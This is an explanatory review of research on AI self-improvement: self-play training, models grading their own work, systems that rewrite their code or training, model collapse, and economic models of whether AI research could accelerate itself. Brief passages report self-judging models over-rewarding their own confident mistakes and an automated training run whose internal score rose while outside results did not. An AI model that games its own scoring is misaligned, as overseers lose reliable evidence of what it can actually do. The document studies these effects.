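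Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same result each time. The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks of the right difficulty. If it solves a task in one attempt out of four, the proposal earns 0.75. A task it always or never solves earns nothing.

A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 mathematics problems chosen by people, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code.

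Larger versions of the same Qwen model gained more, with the 3-billion-parameter version improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 13.2, so the model's existing abilities seem to matter. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-chosen problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems, as Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

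Newer systems apply the idea to longer tasks. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, trained agents in AppWorld, an environment of simulated everyday apps. One agent, the proposer, explores the apps, carries out a task and then describes what it did. The system saves the resulting state of the apps, and a second agent, the solver, succeeds if it reaches the same state. The task is known to be possible because the proposer has already completed it.

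The proposer can also save intermediate states, which are used to give the solver partial credit. An attempt that completes two of four steps scores 0.5 and one that completes only one scores 0.25, so the model can learn from the difference even when every attempt fails.

An agent with 30 billion parameters trained on its own tasks completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, almost as many as the 62.7% it completed when trained on human-written tasks. Training on its own tasks first and human-written ones afterwards worked better than training on human-written ones alone. However, people built AppWorld itself.

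### When the model marks its own work

In R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The system has no program to check the answers, so it treats the most common one as correct. It keeps questions on which the answers partly agree, because total agreement suggests the question is too easy and very little agreement suggests it is too hard.

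In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a small Qwen model. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. Chengsong Huang, a member of the team, had led the work on R-Zero.

The questions were part of the problem. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check samples of them, and it rated 76.5% valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The rest lacked information or contradicted themselves. R-Zero's filter made matters worse, and only about 28% of the questions it kept were valid, probably because badly posed questions make the solver's answers disagree, just as usefully hard ones do.

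To test whether invalid questions caused harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions, but one also contained 507 invalid questions and the other contained repaired versions of those 507. The model scored 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the set with repaired ones.

The questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, the five most common types made up 69% of the sample, compared with 17% in the first round. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares the wording of questions, so it missed the same problem phrased differently. The answers got worse too, and by the tenth round the solver's most common answer was right on about 2% of the valid questions.

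Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. It also uses a frozen copy of the original model to check whether questions are really the same. R-Quest did not collapse. Its score reached 51.6 within the first five rounds and peaked at 51.9 in the tenth, so the later rounds added little. It also wasn't fully self-taught, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, had labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions.

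Other self-play systems also made most of their gains early. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that its models peaked after about 50 training steps and improved little or not at all in later rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. Five rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off later, since R-Zero was also still improving after three.

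Models can also grade work that has no single right answer. In self-rewarding training, introduced by Yuan and others in 2024, a model writes several responses to a request, judges which is best, and learns from those judgments. *SPADE* (2026) describes this as improving both the model's answers and its ability to judge them.

A model that judges its own output misses the same errors when judging as when writing. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, report that such systems can over-reward confident mistakes, so training reinforces the errors the model is least likely to detect. Using a separate model as the judge helps only partly. Language models agree with human judges about 80% of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers and their own writing.

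Models that revise their answers without outside feedback also tend to stop making progress. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

### Systems that change their training or their code

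A model can also write its own training updates. In SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, a model turns new information into training examples, called self-edits, and a training program uses them to update the model's weights. The model is rewarded for edits that improve its performance after the update, so it learns to write more useful ones. People choose the test used to judge whether an update helped. A writer in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge takes a newer study from MIT as a sign that AI could eventually edit weights directly.

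The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program around a model, such as its tools and instructions, but not the model's weights. An agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on coding benchmarks and adds successful versions to an archive from which later ones can develop. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but relies on test results instead of proof.

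Ren and Chen (2026), in *Self-Improvement in Foundation Model Based Agentic Systems*, note that changes of this kind take few resources and are easy to reverse, whereas changes to the weights are slower. More recent systems alter several parts of an agent at once, or change the tests as the agent improves. But agents still do some of this work poorly. On SkillsBench, which tests reusable instructions for agents, instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

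A 2026 system called A-Evolve-Training went further and ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. Over several weeks and four rounds, it chose data and training settings, started the runs and decided which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

During the run, the system's internal score kept rising while its results on the outside test did not. The system detected this gap and began to treat high internal scores as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues consider the run the closest published example of AI carrying out model development from end to end. People still set the goal and the range of changes the system could try, so the run is stronger evidence that AI can carry out post-training than that it can decide what a model should learn.

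AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves algorithms by searching. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests them, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, simplified circuits in the company's chips, and shortened Gemini's training by about 1%.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run would be worth $1 million. Halving the cost would take 69 successive 1% savings. Google can reuse each improvement in later runs, so even small gains accumulate. But the search needs a scorer that people trust, and somebody has to decide which calculations are worth improving.

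Engineers have since used the same method on large-scale code layout and encryption software. Another system, POISE, searches for better reinforcement-learning algorithms for training language models. These algorithms could improve the models used in later searches.

### What people still supplied

All of these systems ran on chips that people had paid for, and nearly all began with a model trained on human-written text.

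| System | Starting point | What checked the results | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models | Python | Three kinds of code puzzle, chosen by people |
| R-Zero | Pretrained model | The model's most common answer | Mathematics, chosen by people |
| R-Quest | Pretrained model and labels from GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, after learning from those labels | Mathematics, chosen by people |
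| Explorer-Zero | Pretrained model | The final state of the apps or simulated world | Written by the model, in environments made by people |
| Self-rewarding models | Pretrained model | The model itself | Open-ended requests |
| SEAL | Pretrained model | Performance after the update | New information, with tests chosen by people |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Existing model and agent code | Coding benchmarks | Programming |
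| AlphaEvolve | Existing language models | An automatic scorer | Algorithms, chosen by people |

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also tried to do without a pretrained model. They began with two networks with random weights. The first wrote programs in a very simple computer language, and the second learned to predict the programs' output.

They rewarded the first network for producing programs that pushed the second network's weights in the direction in which it had recently been improving, on the theory that such programs built on what it had already learned. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are impossible to predict and the second network would learn nothing from them.

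The second network became better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. Its errors fell steadily as Cowsik and colleagues used more compute. When a fixed random process generated the programs instead of the first network, progress was much slower. Useful patterns such as repetition and nested structure apparently occur in both the programs and the real data.

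This is a proof of concept, far from a replacement for pretraining. A model can't learn from running programs that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because the programs don't contain that fact. Cowsik and colleagues also used a little real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks. If the method worked at scale, it might reduce the human text a model needs, but it would require more compute instead.

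### Losing what is rare

When models train only on the output of earlier models, they can gradually lose information about the less common parts of the original data. Shumailov and others demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in Nature in 2024. It is one of the main reasons to doubt that self-improvement can continue without human data.

When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare expressions, unusual facts and uncommon methods of solving problems can disappear, making each generation more uniform than the last. Suppose one sentence in 100 uses a rare expression, and a model learns to use it at exactly that rate. If the model writes 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none contains the expression. In that case, a new model trained only on those sentences would never learn it, and neither would later models trained the same way.

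If the developer keeps the original sentences in the training data, the expression can't disappear completely. Chen and colleagues conclude that closed loops degrade, as theory predicts, but that no practical system has to use one. Laboratories have large collections of human text and can reuse them for every model, but they don't know how much outside information is enough.

A small amount of human data may help a lot. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the model that writes questions a few human examples and mixing human questions into the training data. Information can also come from a verifier, since running a program may reveal something the model didn't know.

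A verifier can remove wrong answers, but unlike human data, it can't restore a good method that the model has stopped using. *G-Zero* (2026), which extends self-play to open-ended writing, describes careful filtering as essential to avoid collapse. Filtering for quality alone could still leave a model that writes well in only one style.

Training can fail even when the verifier is reliable and the questions come from outside the model. In experiments by Lin, cited by Chen and colleagues, a coding model's success rate rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward depended on whether its code worked. This kind of failure seems to come from the training process itself, so keeping human data would not necessarily prevent it.

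### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, which would make the model much more useful even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

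If training only makes a model more reliable at what its pretraining made possible, self-improvement should slow down once the model can do all of those things reliably. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that training on a model's own successful attempts cannot produce an ability that never appears in those attempts. To get further, a laboratory would need a better pretrained model or new information from outside.

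The early plateaus in Dr. Zero and R-Quest fit this explanation, but they could have other causes. R-Quest's solver still often mislabelled its own questions in the tenth round, when its most common answer was verifiably right on only 55% of the valid ones.

Games provide the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against itself, starting from random play. But games have exact rules and clear results, and AlphaZero could play millions of them. A language model that attempts a hard proof at random will almost never produce a correct one to learn from.

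Partial credit can help a model learn tasks it almost never completes. Suppose a task has three steps and a model has a 5% chance of completing each. It will complete the whole task about once in 8,000 attempts, so it would rarely learn anything from a score for the final result. If it earns credit for each step and eventually completes each 90% of the time, it will finish the task 73% of the time. Training only made three existing skills more reliable, but the model can now usually complete a task that was practically impossible for it before.

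Ordinary benchmark scores can't settle whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to find answers it could already produce. Zhao and colleagues, for example, gave their models one attempt at each question, so their results don't show whether the original model would have found the same answers in a thousand attempts. A better test would give both models a very large number of attempts at each question. If the trained model regularly solved problems that the original never solved, that would be much stronger evidence of new abilities.

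Better reliability alone could still make a large difference to AI research, because a longer experiment has more chances for a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model would complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, compared with 37% at 99%.

### Why the checker matters most

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Tests that run a program come second, since they are dependable but may miss faults. Language models acting as judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable signal. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement with stronger verifiers.

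Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In a related survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69% relied on targets a machine could check, such as software tests or multiple-choice answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports a similar concentration on checkable targets in its review of self-play studies.

Tan and colleagues also counted 55 cases of self-improvement across 22 fields. All but two were in fields where researchers could check results by running a test, using a simulation or reproducing a published finding. The number of cases more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new ones was in a field where checking results requires laboratory work or expert judgement.

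A lack of ability doesn't explain this gap. Models scored between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, about as well as in some fields where self-improvement has worked. Yet these five fields had only one case of self-improvement between them, a system that classifies criminal charges. Tan and colleagues found that how easily people could check results predicted the number of cases, even after controlling for the models' abilities.

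Some of the pattern may reflect what researchers choose to study. An experiment with automatic scoring is cheaper to run and easier to publish than one that needs lawyers to grade every answer. The census therefore shows where self-improvement has worked, but not that it is impossible elsewhere.

In AI research, a program can time training code or score a model on a benchmark, but it can't yet determine which research direction is worth six months of a laboratory's work. SoundnessBench tests part of this judgement using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, along with reviewers' ratings of how sound they were. The twelve frontier models tested were consistently too optimistic about the proposals.

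An overly optimistic judge can accept more bad proposals than good ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and the judge accepts all 100 and half of the other 900, 82% of the accepted proposals will be bad. A laboratory that trained its next model to imitate the accepted proposals would mostly be teaching it to write bad proposals that the judge would accept.

Judges might improve along with the models they train. R-Quest's solver became better at assessing questions as it practised. On Li and colleagues' fixed test set, its average accuracy on valid and invalid questions rose from 65% to 73% over ten rounds, and a version with a frozen judge did worse. By the end, the solver rejected 86% of invalid questions, but these figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of valid ones. It had also kept practising on some of the examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol.

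A model that judges research proposals would be harder to train this way. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually work out whether a mathematics question made sense by trying to solve it, but a laboratory may have to spend months and millions of dollars carrying out a proposal for a new training method to find out whether it is good.

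## Whether more AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips

If AI gave a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, the laboratory's progress would depend on how well extra thought could replace extra experiments.

### Measuring how well labour replaces compute

Economists measure how easily researchers can replace chips with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will increase its number of chips per researcher by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

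The standard formula assumes that σ is the same however much labour and compute the laboratory has:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. Labour's share of the research budget is 1−γ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose labour's share is one third, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies research labour by 100. If σ is 2, research output rises to (2/3 + 1/3 × 10)², or 16 times its old level.

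| Research labour multiplied by | Output if σ is 2 | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 16 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Any number, however large | No limit | No limit | 1.5 |

The last column has a ceiling because, when σ is 0.5, the formula works as if people spent one month of each project thinking and then two months waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, each project would still take two months, down from three, so the laboratory could finish at most one and a half times as many projects.

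Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up software progress, though the ceiling can be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. That figure is consistent with equal weights for labour and compute. If labour's weight were one third, the ceiling would be about 7.6 times.

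The same mathematics applies when people are the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that if σ is below 1 and some research tasks still require people, research capacity has a limit even with unlimited compute. With σ at 0.5, a laboratory could increase its capacity at most 4-fold if AI could do half of the tasks, and at most 100-fold if AI could do 90% of them.

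### What four laboratories bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on changes in relative prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is about 0.5.

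Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rent for the chips each company was probably using that year. They had almost no data on research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year.

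Their first version of the formula uses labour and raw compute, and gives a σ of 2.58. Their second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, on the theory that larger models need larger experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10, which the formula doesn't allow, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

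Both versions start with companies spending a growing share of their research money on compute. One uses the price of raw compute, which fell a lot relative to wages. If companies needed chips and people in fixed proportions, they would have spent a smaller share on chips as chips got cheaper, so the rising share suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose faster than wages because those models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If companies spent a growing share on compute even as it got more expensive in this sense, they probably couldn't easily do without it.

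| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. But for raw compute, calculating prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below 1, where the formula has a ceiling.

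The second version has a more serious problem because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. The data therefore can't show a company running fewer of these experiments as they became more expensive, which is what would happen if it were substituting researchers for compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. It probably did. At the Allen Institute for AI, at least, development took a much larger share of the compute for Olmo 3 than for earlier models.

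Whitfill and Wu also give an argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have made no difference to σ, but it cut the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. However, they had calculated research compute from training compute, so a large change isn't surprising.

They conclude that it isn't clear which version is correct, because the data are unreliable and cover only four companies. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even a reliable estimate of σ from those years would apply to human researchers whose numbers doubled or tripled each year, and σ might be different if AI labour suddenly increased a hundredfold.

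Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence will have to come from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour would probably be too small a change to be useful. In the example above, it raises output by 30% if σ is 2 and by 20% if σ is 0.5, a difference that a survey could easily miss. With ten times the labour, output triples if σ is 2 and rises by about 40% if σ is 0.5. Most laboratories couldn't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they could give some teams ten times as many AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues also propose.

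### Improvements that need large models

Experiment size matters more if the best ideas look unimpressive in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablation experiments, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same accuracy. Their model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Replacing its modern activation function (the calculation each unit applies to its input) with an older one raised the compute needed by 17%. An older way of representing word order raised it by 44%, and an older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, raised it by 87%. Changing the schedule for the size of those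 adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

The improvements also overlapped. If the separate effects of four of them had multiplied, training would have become 3.4 times as efficient, but reversing all four together showed that they made it only 1.3 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

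They then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer at the lowest accuracy they compared, and 26 times as much at a higher accuracy. The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so it can keep growing for years after the Transformer was invented.

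A second large gain came from a better way of dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI published a recommendation in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected it in 2022. The two perform about equally well at moderate scale, but at frontier scale the correction is equivalent to having nearly 10 times as much compute.

The total gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, was a factor of 21,400. The Transformer accounted for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, leaving only about 2.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues first estimated a total gain of 6,930 times for 2012 to 2023 and later 3,360, or a little more than a doubling every year.

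Cunningham and colleagues base their yearly efficiency gains of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier on this study. The lower rate matches a gain of just under 100 times over 11 years. The higher rate matches the original figure of 22,000, which is somewhat more than Gundlach and colleagues could explain. At those rates, training would become about 98 times as efficient in five years at the frontier, where compute is growing, but less than 8 times as efficient at small scale.

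If training runs stopped growing, the advantages of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would remain but would stop increasing, and further gains would have to come from new ideas. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the same inventions would have produced only a 155-fold gain, instead of the 21,400-fold gain, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer.

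However, a laboratory whose stock of chips stopped growing today would still be working at a very large scale. Forethought points out that each new scale may make different improvements possible, and researchers have had little time to explore the newest. A million AI researchers might find many such improvements, so we can't infer how fast they would progress from the past rate of progress at small scale.

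The exact figures are also uncertain because they are extrapolated from tiny models to enormous ones. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the measured difference between the two designs' trends by 25% in either direction, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The study covers only pretraining and includes no experiments on data quality.

### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect AI labour to overcome the shortage of chips think better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, raising the success rate to one in five doubles the number of discoveries from the same chips. Perfect judgement would multiply the original number by ten, and any further increase would require more experiments.

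Agents don't yet show this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues note that the agents' gains in the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. They compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit they can reach. A hundred more copies of the same AI model might pursue the same easy improvements. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a penalty for many researchers working in parallel, but they haven't yet estimated it.

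Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of the final run's compute gives an accurate answer, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. But labs already use small experiments, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so to increase the number of useful tests, AI would have to make these experiments more informative.

This method can mislead researchers. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation, which Chinchilla corrected, was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped models trained with little compute but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering worked best. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the improvements that help most at large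 scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several small sizes and following the trend. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with eight old chips in three days. They couldn't determine exactly how large the advantage would become, but a laboratory choosing between two designs may only need to know which one improves faster as it gets larger. However, they were testing an invention already known to work, while AI researchers would have to spot the next one among thousands of failures.

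Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient code would let the same chips run more experiments of any size. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that this gain cancels out. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a better model with the same chips, and a full-sized test of the next idea then takes as many chips as before. The laboratory can run more experiments only if it makes its final runs smaller or if small experiments are informative enough.

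Making code more efficient also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up only one of two equally long steps, the whole process can also become at most twice as fast. Gains depend on the starting code too. Agents gained far less in the speedrun, where people had already improved the code, than in Anthropic's own speed test.

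Post-training may offer larger gains for less compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. By DeepSeek's figures, turning V3 into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as training V3. If AI researchers could find several more improvements like this, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less.

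But a final run that uses little compute can follow a long search that uses a lot of it, as happened in the post-training of Olmo 3. Small models may also be poor substitutes for large ones in these experiments. If a small model almost never solves a task that a large one sometimes solves, it has almost no successes to learn from, and the training method would wrongly appear not to work. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably does become more effective with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence for this.

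### Researchers that run on the same chips

The examples so far leave out the inference compute needed to run AI agents. With a fixed stock of chips, that compute has to come from experiments or another use. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Suppose a laboratory uses all its research chips for experiments, and a third of those chips could instead run enough agents to raise its research labour 100-fold. Labour's share is again one third.

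| σ | Output if agents get a third of the chips | Best share of chips for agents | Output at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 times | 99% | 34 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 33% | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | No gain | 4% | 1.4 times |

If σ is 0.5, the loss of experiments cancels the benefit of a hundred times as much labour, and the laboratory would do better to run about a tenth as many agents. If σ is 2, it should give up nearly all its experiments and use the chips to run agents.

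How laboratories divide their chips could therefore provide the evidence that Whitfill and Wu lacked. If agents became as capable as human researchers, labour would probably be a poor replacement for experiments if a well-run laboratory still gave agents only a few percent of its research chips, and a good one if their share kept rising past a third. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't show which case holds, because the company didn't give the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running agents for research.

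## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes how AI's help with research could compound, with each new model arriving sooner than the last. But the time between models keeps shrinking only if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make a laboratory's next AI model more capable, the more capable model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the added effort improves the algorithms further. Progress speeds up by itself if a 1% improvement in the algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, and slows down if the further improvement is less than 1%.

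The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

In the model, everything else stays fixed, so the laboratory hires nobody, gathers no new data and buys no more chips for training, experiments or running agents.

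In symbols, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

[ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of improvement, R is research effort (people, experiments and agents combined) and C is AI capability. The symbol ε means elasticity, so ε(R,C) is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%.

The part in square brackets is the return to research. It depends on ε(Ȧ,A), the effect of past progress on later progress. If this is 0, earlier discoveries make no difference. If it is −1, doubling efficiency halves the improvement that the same effort produces, and the return to research is half as large as it would be at 0. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research.

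The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ divided by A. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if Ȧ rises by more than 1%.

### Putting numbers into the formula

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and experimental compute have also roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1.

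Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This makes the response of capability to efficiency about 6.5 on their scale. A different scale would change both this number and the second term, but their product would stay the same.

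With these two values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much an extra point adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period. In an early 2025 trial, for instance, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

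Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration over that period. They don't calculate how quickly progress would slow down, but their numbers allow a rough estimate, assuming that past progress neither helps nor hinders later progress and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, better AI makes each month's improvement about 3.8 times (10^0.585) as large as it was at first. But because efficiency is now ten times as high, its percentage growth rate has fallen to about 38% of what it was.

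If a laboratory's efficiency tripled every year at first, it would by then be growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. On these assumptions, the tenfold gain would take about three and a half years. It would take about eight if better models added nothing to research, so even a loop this weak would more than halve the time.

### How easily the verdict changes

The first term depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues complete the calculation only for a threefold yearly gain, which is an estimate for pretraining alone. The other two rows below extend the calculation to estimates that cover all of training, and keep the growth of research effort and all other inputs the same.

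| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research productivity needed per ECI point | Product if the actual rise is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.23 |

If efficiency improves tenfold every year, 9% per point is more than enough and the verdict reverses.

However, the tenfold estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. If efficiency rises tenfold and training compute fivefold in a year, a response of 6.5 implies a gain of about 25 ECI points, but the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year. The numbers would agree if training compute had barely grown, or if the response were about 3.8. With a response of 3.8, the product is about 0.7, which is again too low for the loop to sustain itself.

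Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents, because they don't know how much laboratories spend on agents. If research effort had grown tenfold a year, as efficiency did, the return to research would be back at 1.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 15% in total and the next eight multiplied it by about 3.5, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent rate would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

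The calculation also leaves out two other loops. In one, AI finds ways to run agents with less compute, so the same chips can run more agents to improve the training algorithms. This could raise the total above 1 even if the main loop alone were below 1. But in METR's speedrun, agents made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, which suggests that this loop is weak for now.

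In the other loop, better models bring in revenue that can pay for more training chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models explained all of this growth, each ECI point would increase revenue by about 7%. If laboratories then increased their training chips in proportion, the loop would add about 0.48, bringing the total to just over 1. This estimate is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more customers adopt existing models. An acceleration that needed this loop would also depend on continued investment in chips.

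In a note published by METR, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

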